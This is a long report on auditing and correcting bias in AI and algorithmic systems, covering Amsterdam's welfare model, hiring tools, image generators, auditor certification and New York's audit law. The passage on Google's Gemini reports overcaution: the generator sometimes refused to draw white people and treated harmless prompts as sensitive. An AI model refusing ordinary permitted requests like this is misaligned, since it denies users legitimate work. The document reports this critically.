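In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it really needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

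Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the applications that deserved flagging. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on data in which most cases were worth investigating, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city had not reweighted by sex. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, so if they looked harder for faults in non-Dutch applicants' files, fewer of those flags would have counted as mistakes.

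Chance is another possible explanation, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for detecting a gap like this. Suppose half came from men, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of those men, close to the rate for Dutch applicants in testing. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 137 wrong flags among 800 women, compared with 112 among 800 men. A z-test on those counts gives about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The city would have needed about 2,100 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence if the actual rates were higher than 14%, so judging it requires the counts as well as the percentage.

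The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, in which case the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

#### The decision to stop

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have supplied enough applications to detect the gap in the example above. In late November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot instead. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

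The decision was reasonable even if the reversed bias was partly due to chance. A model that leads to more people being investigated, without a noticeably higher proportion of faulty applications being found, offers little benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. However, the city went back to caseworkers whose screening its own test had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. The register entry, last updated in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among its advantages and omits the pilot's results.

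### Who bears the cost of reweighting

Amsterdam's records can't be used to separate the effect of reweighting from the effects of changes in the applicants or errors in the labels. Ionescu and colleagues isolated the effect of reweighting by simulating data in which every label was correct. They varied the size of one group and the proportion of true cases in it, then trained six kinds of model with and without the weights.

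Reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by missing more true cases in the group where they were more common. The damage was greatest when that group was a minority. In one set of simulations, the minority made up a fifth of the records, and 13.5% of its members were true cases, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting raised the minority's rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, and the rest came from finding more cases in the majority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

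Whether such a shift is harmful depends on how the model is used and whether its labels are accurate. A missed case can leave a patient untreated, but it spares a welfare applicant an investigation. Ionescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with labels using postpartum depression in the United States, where women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening. If doctors have missed many of their cases, the records will understate how common the condition is among them, and reweighting may partly correct the error. If the records are accurate and the condition is more common in a minority, reweighting will make the model miss more patients from that group. An auditor therefore has to check the labels before recommending reweighting.

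### Student-assessment models that resisted correction

Standard corrections barely change some disparities. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Adaptive learning software uses such predictions to decide what students should practise and when they have mastered a skill. The researchers trained four types of model on two datasets: 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from 118,971 pupils on the platform Eedi, and about 167,000 assessments taken by Open University students.

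The study's main measure, ABROCA, compares how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones in two groups. For each group, the auditor plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. ABROCA is the area between the two curves, which is zero when they coincide. On Eedi, all four models predicted poorer pupils' answers less accurately than other pupils', with an ABROCA of 0.018 to 0.023. The disparity is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

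Dang and colleagues then tried two corrections, reweighting and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network predicts the student's group from the main model's internal calculations, and the main model is trained to make that prediction harder. Neither correction changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015, with one exception. Adversarial training on the Open University data cut one model's gender disparity from 0.019 to 0.004, but the model's accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.711 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reduction in disparity was not statistically distinguishable from zero, because such an inaccurate model gives erratic results.

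A programming error is unlikely to explain the failure. At a weak setting, the second network learned to recognise the group in some of the models, but at full strength it did no better than chance. The main models therefore seemed to carry little usable information about the group, yet the disparity remained. Dang and colleagues suspect that the disparity comes from errors and gaps in the data, which neither method can repair.

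The choice of measure may also explain part of the result. ABROCA depends only on how a model ranks the answers within each group. If a correction raised every poorer pupil's score by the same amount, more of them would pass the cut-off for mastery, but their ROC curve, and therefore ABROCA, would not change. Reweighting works largely by shifting a group's scores. Ionescu and colleagues counted decisions at a cut-off and found clear effects, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

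Changing the model's design did reduce the disparity on Eedi. The most accurate model had the largest disparity and was the only one that learned the difficulty of each question. When the researchers removed that component, the disparity (measured by ABROCA) fell from 0.023 to 0.018, the same as in the other models, but accuracy fell from 0.807 to 0.766. Because accuracy fell by about four points and the disparity by only half a point, predictions almost certainly got worse for poorer pupils as well as richer ones.

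### Correcting a language model

The easiest fix for a language model is to instruct it not to discriminate. In the matchmaking audit by Naik and colleagues, telling Llama 4 to ignore caste narrowed the gap between same-caste and cross-caste ratings by about a third. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions can work in a simple hiring test but fail in a realistic one. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and downloadable ones, including Gemma 3.

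The researchers added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details added, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The models could also infer race from information such as a candidate's college. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

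Karvonen and Marks then edited the internals of the downloadable models:

1. They gave the model texts that differed in signals of race or sex and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads.
2. They used the difference between the groups' average activations to find a direction that represents the trait.
3. While the model assessed candidates, they set its activations along that direction to a neutral value, so that this part of the calculation was the same for everyone.

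The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one, while the models' general performance changed little. It worked in realistic settings even though the researchers had found the directions with simple artificial examples. It is the most successful correction described here, but it requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who uses GPT-4o through the API cannot apply it. An edit for race and sex also may not reduce bias related to age or disability.

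Training can also reverse a bias instead of removing it. Gao and colleagues interpret the change between GPT-3.5 and later models this way, but developers changed much else between those generations, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, an audit should report the direction of each gap as well as its size.

### Overcorrection in images

Google's Gemini is the best-known case of a bias correction applied where it made no sense. In February 2024, users found that its image generator drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

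Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in a company blog post on 23 February. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people that August, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users.

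An auditor who used only neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", could have judged the tuning a success. To catch the fault, the auditor would also have needed to test prompts that specify a group or a historical setting, and to count refusals for each group.

Barve and colleagues tested a correction that adapts to each request. They generated 1,200 images from 100 prompts with DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stability AI's generator. GPT-4o answered 9 to 12 questions about stereotypes in the images, covering features such as sex, clothing, props and background. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to avoid stereotypes, then generated new images. For example, "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city.

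| Prompts about | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectives, such as "rude" | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

The score is the share of questions for which GPT-4o marked a stereotype as present. Many of the questions concern clothes and surroundings, so the score can fall a long way without any change in who appears. After GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, every dietitian was still a woman and every furious person was still a man. Because GPT-4o also marked the results, it may have favored the features it had written into the prompts. The researchers agreed with 88% of a sample of its labels, but the people who checked them were members of the same team.

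The new images also lost detail, often showing groups in generic city settings that removed local character along with the stereotypes. The people Barve and colleagues interviewed often expected stereotyped pictures but wanted diversity, and comparing the two sets of images could change their minds. One participant thought the original, mostly Western images of "a beautiful person" matched expectations, then preferred the new set for its variety of dress and ethnicity. A fix that users dislike may not last, so a system's owner has reason to test whether the new images are useful as well as whether they avoid stereotypes.

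### How to retest a corrected system

The auditor should write the retest plan before the owner makes the fix, so that neither can choose the most flattering result afterwards.

1. **Repeat the original measure.** Keep the same groups, cut-offs and definitions. In the Open University data, the models' gender disparity was significant when a pass meant a mark of 40 or 70, but not 60. If the fix involves retraining, train the model several times with and without it. Dang and colleagues found that retraining alone could move the gender disparity by about 0.003, more than the corrections usually did.
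2. **Add a second measure that the fix could make worse.** If the fix equalises selection rates, compare missed cases. For a language model, count refusals by group, because Kashif and colleagues found that scoring tools tend to treat a polite refusal as unbiased. A fix that makes the model refuse one group more often could therefore look like an improvement.
3. **Use fresh data.** The applications that revealed the bias are a poor test of the repair, since the owner may have adjusted the model until it did well on them. The new data should resemble current use, and should include cases where the correction ought to have no effect. A pilot needs enough people in each group to detect the smallest gap that would matter.
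4. **Check groups that the fix did not target.** These include combinations such as migrant women, whom the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam about. Report each group's rate before and after the fix as well as the gap, to show whether the worse-off group gained or the other group lost. Look at individual uses too. On Eedi, the disparity for the worst mathematics topic was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure.
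5. **Measure the cost in accuracy, for each group separately.** Overall accuracy can stay the same while mistakes move from one group to another. The owner should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and what will replace the system if no correction stays within that limit. If the replacement is human judgement, the auditor should test it with the same measures.

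## What auditors need to know and how they are trained

Testing a system, correcting it and testing it again requires knowledge of statistics, law and how people use the system. An auditor must also be able to judge evidence that other people have produced. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which shows how a system behaved under particular conditions, from auditing, which involves judging whether the evidence is good enough to support a conclusion. The paper is about robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when conditions change, but the distinction applies to fairness too.

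### Skills and the mistakes they prevent

An auditor who does not know statistics may call a tool fair because a gap between ten men and ten women was not statistically significant, or may pool the data for all positions and miss disparities like those in the pymetrics records. Specialists also make mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran paired Black names with weaker résumés, but they knew how to find and correct the error.

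Auditors need to know how people use a system's results, as well as statistics, to measure the right thing. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, with recruiters much more likely to contact the people on the first page. Suppose the tool scores 100 men and 100 women and recommends 50 of each. The impact ratio for recommendations is 1.00. But if 16 men and 4 women appear on the first page, the rates are 16% and 4%, and the impact ratio is 0.25. An auditor who doesn't know how recruiters see the results would check only the recommendations and pass the tool.

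Auditors also need to know enough about how models are built to check a vendor's claims about its product. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the audit firm Eticas, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that some clients had bought a platform to detect and reduce bias. When her firm examined the platform, it was not doing that.

An auditor who doesn't know discrimination law may recommend an illegal correction, such as a separate pass mark for women in a US hiring test. Legal knowledge also goes out of date. The criteria that Lam and colleagues published in 2024 require significance calculations to satisfy the federal Uniform Guidelines, which the Justice Department declared unconstitutional in June 2026. An auditor who hasn't checked the rules since 2024 would cite a standard that the federal government no longer defends.

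Someone on the audit team also has to know the subject matter. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, showed teachers in Hawaii AI-generated pictures that misrepresented an ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp used to decorate cloth. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of the object, so they could not recognise the mistake.

Interviews with affected people can reveal harms that were not on the auditor's list. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people with disabilities reviewed generated images and noticed that they mostly showed disabled people as sad, lonely and inactive wheelchair users. An auditor who only counted how often disabled people appeared could have reported that the generator represented them well.

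The last group of skills comes from financial auditing: checking evidence, staying independent and forming an opinion. An auditor who can't check evidence may accept good results that came from an older version of the tool. One who isn't independent may produce a report that readers dismiss as marketing, as critics did with the pymetrics audit. An auditor who lists ratios without giving an opinion leaves the reader to decide what they mean.

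### What an assurance audit asks of the auditor

Lam and colleagues built their framework around these skills. They call it a criterion audit because the auditor compares the system with a published list of conditions and decides from evidence whether it meets each one. The list must come from a particular law or standard. The framework also requires auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, follow professional rules on ethics and quality, and publish at least part of the result.

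In the version they develop most fully, the system's owner runs the tests and the auditor checks them:

1. The auditor learns how the system works from a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The owner submits documents. The auditor reads them, asks for more where necessary, and forms a provisional opinion on each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation or by examining official messages.
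4. The auditor publishes a report stating which criteria the system met, the overall result and a formal opinion. The owner may review the draft, but only for factual errors and important omissions.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

To apply this to New York's Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The law itself requires only an analysis of disparate impact. For that analysis, an auditor asks why the owner counted, for example, an interview rather than a job offer as success. For governance, the auditor checks that someone is responsible for addressing bias, has enough influence to change the product, and was doing that job before the audit began. For risk assessment, the auditor checks that the owner has identified and evaluated the risks of bias. If different specialists handle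 the three areas, they have to share what they learn, so that whoever discovers the first-page problem tells the person checking the ratios.

Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run their own tests may be too involved to judge them impartially. They also admit that an auditor who only reviews the owner's tests may rubber-stamp them. This risk is greatest when the auditor is weak in statistics, because a correct calculation on badly chosen data can look convincing. Reviewing tests therefore requires much the same technical knowledge as running them, though the audit team can divide that knowledge among its members.

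### Courses and certificates

| Certificate | Who can take it | Study | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABL AI's Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor | Mainly the company's own auditors; some other students | Five courses of about a week each, then a practical project | At least 70% on quizzes and the project, then an exam of about 40 questions |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | Holders of an approved audit or accounting qualification | Candidates choose how to prepare | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes |
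| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Anyone, starting with a foundations course | Varies; five weeks for the course on hiring tools | A series of exams |

#### BABL AI

BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, which cover machine learning, risk assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and audit practice. The statistics course includes standard errors and basic significance tests, and is meant to teach non-technical auditors enough to talk to specialists. The final exam, held over Zoom, is mostly non-technical, and any equations are provided in the questions. One sample case study concerns a tool that ranks job applicants by how closely their résumés match a job description.

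According to the handbook, the programme prepares people for entry-level work under an experienced auditor and is not meant to teach everything needed to audit without supervision. Clients should check which certificate an auditor holds. Anyone who watches the lectures and passes the quizzes for all five courses receives a professional certificate, but only those who also complete the project, agree to a code of ethics and pass the exam become certified auditors, a status they must renew every year.

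BABL AI sells audits and training, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its staff wrote the paper by Lam and colleagues, which calls for trained and accredited auditors. The argument may still be right, but a law requiring such auditors would bring the company business.

#### ISACA

ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, requires candidates for its AI exam to already hold a qualification, usually its own Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA). Certified internal auditors and several kinds of accountant can also enter if they specialise in IT audit or advice. Candidates need 450 points on a scale from 200 to 800 to pass, according to *ISACA AAIA*, a datasheet for a preparation course from the cybersecurity company Check Point.

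AI operations make up 46% of ISACA's exam, governance and risk 33%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%, according to the careers site Tech Jacks Solutions. None of these areas is specifically about bias. The entry rules make it likely that a holder of the credential can plan an audit and handle evidence, but they don't require candidates to have measured a disparity. ISACA earns money from the exam and sells manuals, a review course, a workshop and a database of more than 200 practice questions.

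#### ForHumanity

ForHumanity, a US charity, writes its own audit criteria, trains auditors to apply them and licenses practitioners. It describes the training as free and open to anyone. Most courses are recorded lectures. The course on hiring tools covers more than 65 uses of software, from job searches to dismissal. It leads to auditor status only for people already certified in ForHumanity's general governance scheme or its EU AI Act scheme. Others receive an expert certificate.

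ForHumanity is more confident about its graduates than BABL AI is, describing those who complete its EU AI Act course as well equipped to conduct third-party audits. But the course teaches criteria that ForHumanity planned to submit for European approval, so passing it shows knowledge of one organisation's reading of the law. ForHumanity is a charity and offers the training for free, but it gains influence when more auditors use its criteria.

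#### Universities and shorter courses

University teaching ranges from research methods to exam preparation. Head and Metaxa's lecture on AI auditing traces the method back to housing tests. MacEwan University (2025), in Canada, describes AI auditing as a core skill for many auditors. It offers a continuing-education course with ISACA that prepares students for the exam for CISA, a general qualification in auditing information systems. Passing the exam is a step towards AAIA.

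Other providers have lower requirements. IEEE, the engineers' association, markets a 3.5-day programme in AI ethics, with a certificate and exam fee of $499 for members and $649 for others. The US government's NICCS training catalogue lists *Certified AI Auditor Assessor (CAIAA)*, a private company's course with no prerequisites. GSDC has used a half-price offer with a countdown clock to advertise a course for lead auditors with "16+ hours of learning".

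The GSDC course teaches ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It trains people to check whether a company has suitable policies and follows them, which helps with the governance part of a fairness audit but not with measuring selection rates. Since "AI auditor" can mean any of these things, an employer choosing one will learn more from reading a previous audit report and asking who supervised it than from the title of a certificate.

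### Counting and accrediting auditors

In 2022 *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them. The list included researchers, campaigners and regulators, so it was not a count of auditors. In the accompanying survey, 37% of respondents had taken part in an audit. That share of the full list would be about 160 people, but the respondents may not have been typical. Those who had done audits had worked on social media, hiring, consumer goods, insurance, credit and local government. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, one of ten interviewees, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

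*Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, published by BCS, the professional body for computing, reports that AI assurance added an estimated £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024, and that this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI are removed. These figures cover every kind of AI assurance and don't show how many people can carry out a fairness audit. The law firm Wiggin (2025) notes that British assurance providers struggle to hire people with adequate skills.

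*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended a formal system for evaluating and possibly accrediting auditors. Two years later, Lam and colleagues found that lawmakers had focused on auditors' independence and given little guidance on their qualifications. New York, for example, bars auditors who helped build, use or distribute the tool, or who have a financial interest in the companies that did. Audits published there contain errors, and the regulator has missed violations.

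Britain has begun work on professional standards. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the UK government judged the market too young for a scheme to certify firms on their skills and practices. It planned a consortium to prepare for one, which launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need. The consortium will also map what information auditors require from the companies they assess. A certification or registration scheme for individuals may follow.

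Another option is to accredit the firms. The national accreditation service, UKAS, would check that a firm is competent, impartial and consistent. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of technical standards to check firms against. One existing standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It includes clauses on conflicts of interest, liability and proof of auditors' knowledge (ISO/IEC, 2025). But these bodies certify how a company manages AI, so a certificate does not mean that anyone has tested the company's hiring tool for bias.

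The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, founded in late 2023, planned to offer training, develop certification standards and eventually investigate members who broke its rules. Its founders included the heads of Eticas and BABL AI, which both sell bias audits, so the association would be regulating a market in which some of its founders do business.

Accreditation doesn't settle who checks the accreditors. Lam and colleagues use the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" to describe how people who stop trusting companies ask auditors to check them, and then need someone to check the auditors. When auditors publish their methods and results, outsiders can do some of that checking.

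### Whether training improves detection

Researchers could test whether training makes people better at finding bias by giving auditors 20 systems, 10 of them with planted disparities, and scoring the results. The score would have to include false alarms, because otherwise an auditor who flagged all 20 systems would get a perfect score. A comparison group without the training would show how much of any improvement came from practice. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities to check their own analysis, not to grade people. The exams set by BABL AI and ISACA test knowledge, so passing one doesn't show how many disparities an auditor would find or miss.

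The closest evidence comes from *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of two-hour workshops with 17 people aged 13 to 17, most of them girls and most with some computing experience. The participants tried to make an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions produce something wrong or harmful. After a 15-minute lesson on bias, they tried again for about half as long as the first time.

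| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about identity, such as race or occupation | 11.4% (13 of 114) | 48.4% (31 of 64) |
| Problems found that were harmful biases | 34.5% (38 of 110) | 69.7% (46 of 66) |

Counts worked out from the published percentages show that participants found more harmful biases after the lesson, 46 compared with 38, although they had half the time. The other problems they found, such as misinformation and distorted pictures, fell from 72 to 20, more than the shorter time would explain. The lesson seems to have shifted their attention from other faults to bias, which is useful for a fairness audit but less so for a general search for harm.

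Participants may also have learned what to look for from the lesson's examples of biased results for "secretary" and "a wedding", and imitated them. Practice could explain some of the change, since there was no comparison group. The researchers agreed with the problems that participants marked as successes, which suggests few false alarms, but nobody knows how many biases the participants missed.

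Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern among university students looking for bias in an image generator. Those who viewed more worked examples reported more problems per prompt (correlation 0.77), though this may be because keen students both read more examples and wrote more reports. Some of those who read the most submitted close variations on what they had read. Examples helped people get started, but a course that relies on them could produce auditors who find only familiar kinds of bias.

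### What students found with WeAudit

Deng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether ordinary users could produce reports that developers would find useful. Their website, WeAudit, displays the results of two prompts side by side, along with worked examples and topics others have explored. Users then fill in a form about what is harmful and to whom. In two university classes, 45 students spent 40 minutes testing the image generator Stable Diffusion. They submitted 164 reports and could discuss them online for three weeks. The researchers asked 84 paid participants to check whether the reports made sense, and showed the results to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry.

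Comparing images revealed problems that weren't apparent when images were viewed alone. About three quarters of the reports compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality. Labels for race and sex would not have detected that difference.

The industry practitioners valued the explanations of who was harmed and why, which ordinary ratings of outputs don't provide. Several said that comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first. Deng and colleagues warn that setting priorities this way may protect a company from embarrassment more than it helps the people harmed. The practitioners were judging reports about a generator chosen for the study and imagining how they might use them, so their approval doesn't show that such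 reports lead to corrections.

Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the form had no question about what the picture was for. A group of white faces might be a serious fault in a recruitment poster but accurate in a picture of a particular historical event. Some practitioners also wanted severity ratings so they could sort the reports. An auditor collecting user complaints should therefore ask about the intended use, the group affected, the severity of the harm and what a better result would look like.

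When volunteers checked the reports, on average about 80% of them could understand why a reporter found an output harmful, and most disagreement came from unclear writing. But in a few cases, most of the volunteers did not understand a harm that every member of the research team did. The researchers suspect that these reporters came from groups with few members among the volunteers. A majority vote would have thrown out these reports, which people with unusual knowledge were best placed to write.

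Like specialists, the students focused mostly on race and gender, which accounted for 69% of the tags they used for affected groups. Seeing which topics others had neglected prompted a few students to try new ones, and one tested images of disabled people. Some practitioners suggested paying people extra to explore neglected topics.

### Local knowledge in Hawaii

Zhao and colleagues turned to teachers in Hawaii for their knowledge of Hawaiian language and culture, which public schools there must teach. Many teachers there use AI to prepare lessons. In March 2025, the researchers held four one-hour workshops for 22 teachers on the island of Oʻahu. They discussed problems the teachers had met, showed them examples of AI output and asked them to design tools for checking it.

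One example was a maths problem about picking pineapples. It names no racial group and its arithmetic works, so it would probably pass a standard bias test. Most of the teachers found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaii. They also noticed that a generated "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" looked decades old and contained only Polynesian children, although many pupils at one teacher's school were white. One teacher pointed out that someone in Kansas might accept the picture as accurate. Another had caught ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about the figure Maui that her pupils must learn.

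These findings show what local knowledge can add, but the researchers chose the pineapple problem and the classroom picture in advance, with advice from Hawaiian educators, so the workshops can't show how often teachers would notice such bias unprompted. The teachers' knowledge also varied. Some saw nothing biased in the pineapple problem, and many teachers in Hawaii have moved there recently from the mainland. Recruiting local teachers as auditors would therefore not guarantee that anyone on the team knew the culture well.

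Some of the teachers' concerns would be hard to turn into corrections. Versions of a traditional story differ, so there may be no single right answer to compare an output with. Teachers also wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person, which ordinary citations do not include. A developer would need a collection of trusted sources to supply this information, but some teachers were reluctant to put their materials online for fear of misuse. They also disagreed about who should run a checking system. Some preferred state education officials, while others wanted no government involvement.

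### Asking a crowd which biases matter

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a much larger group of auditors with no special knowledge in a study of AI agents, which make decisions for a user while carrying out tasks. They created everyday decisions from a US government time-use survey, then had GPT-5.4 make each decision as characters of different races, genders or political views, with 20 characters in each group. In one decision, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with all of those in every other political group.

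The researchers collected 506 cases with a statistically significant difference. They discarded decisions that showed no difference, let the program try again up to three times, and did not correct for the number of attempts. The collection shows where such differences can occur, but not how common they are.

They then asked 500 US adults to compare pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and choose which one more urgently needed a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices. On pairs that many people saw, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. The combined choices still contained some information, since 70 cases ranked clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 expected if people had chosen at random.

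Participants gave priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where every character in a group acted alike. The size of the gap between groups affected their choices only for political views. One participant chose a case about meals over one about childcare because everyone eats but not everyone has children. An impact ratio doesn't include considerations like these, but an auditor could use them to decide what to examine first.

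The crowd was less reliable at recognising stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it was realistic. When male characters called caregivers more often than female ones, a participant doubted the figures because women are "more attentive to children's needs". Some participants therefore accepted results that confirmed a stereotype and rejected those that contradicted one. In another case, every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and the crowd ranked this case 276th of 306.

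Alexander and colleagues recommend using such rankings to guide further investigation, not to decide whether a difference is harmful. They would keep minority opinions alongside the ranking and include members of the portrayed group among each case's judges. They also suggest asking whether a person's race or gender is a legitimate reason for the agent's decision, because it is harder to rely on a stereotype when answering that question than when judging whether the behaviour seems realistic.

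## What New York City's compulsory audits have shown

Owners, researchers and journalists chose to carry out most of the audits described so far. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited every year. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, as Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). Researchers and state officials have since examined how many employers published audits, what the audits contain and how well the city enforces the law.

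### What the law requires

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The regulator, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to help employers decide whom to hire or promote, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. It does so when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's opinion. The law applies to screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover a tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply.

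Whether a tool needs an audit depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two companies rent a program that scores résumés. The first interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores and considers nothing else, so it needs an audit. The second gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's rating, so it doesn't need one. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. The law doesn't require the vendor to have the tool audited.

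| | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two | Age, disability, pregnancy and other traits |
| Results | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios | A passing mark, or any action if a ratio is low |
| Data | Records of real use, or test data if there are too few records | Rules for making test data, or for how many records are enough |
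| Auditor | Someone with no role in the tool and no significant financial interest in the employer or vendor | Training, or approval by the city |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, or a link to one | A central register or a standard format |

Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Industry lobbying influenced how the rules define a covered tool and contributed to the omission of traits such as disability and age, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

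Employers who break the law face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using a tool. They do not have to offer another form of assessment unless a different law requires it, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

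### Why few employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each one. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. It may also have broken the law by never commissioning an audit or by keeping the results private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many employers should have published an audit but did not. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates,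 so it is a poor guide to sectors such as retail and warehousing.

The researchers asked employers whether the survey had missed anything, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. One employer in the survey posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was exempt. Employers may sincerely believe such claims, since the definition is loose, but an exemption also saves them the cost and publicity of an audit.

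Several auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) said that some employers with tools covered by the law had paid for audits and then declined to publish the results. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Selective publication would explain the contrast, although the auditors gave impressions rather than counts.

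An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Fines for a single violation that lasted all year would total at most $547,500 ($1,500 a day), and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and Wright and colleagues found no legal protection for employers who disclose one. The risk of federal action has fallen since the EEOC dropped disparate-impact claims in 2025, but applicants can still sue.

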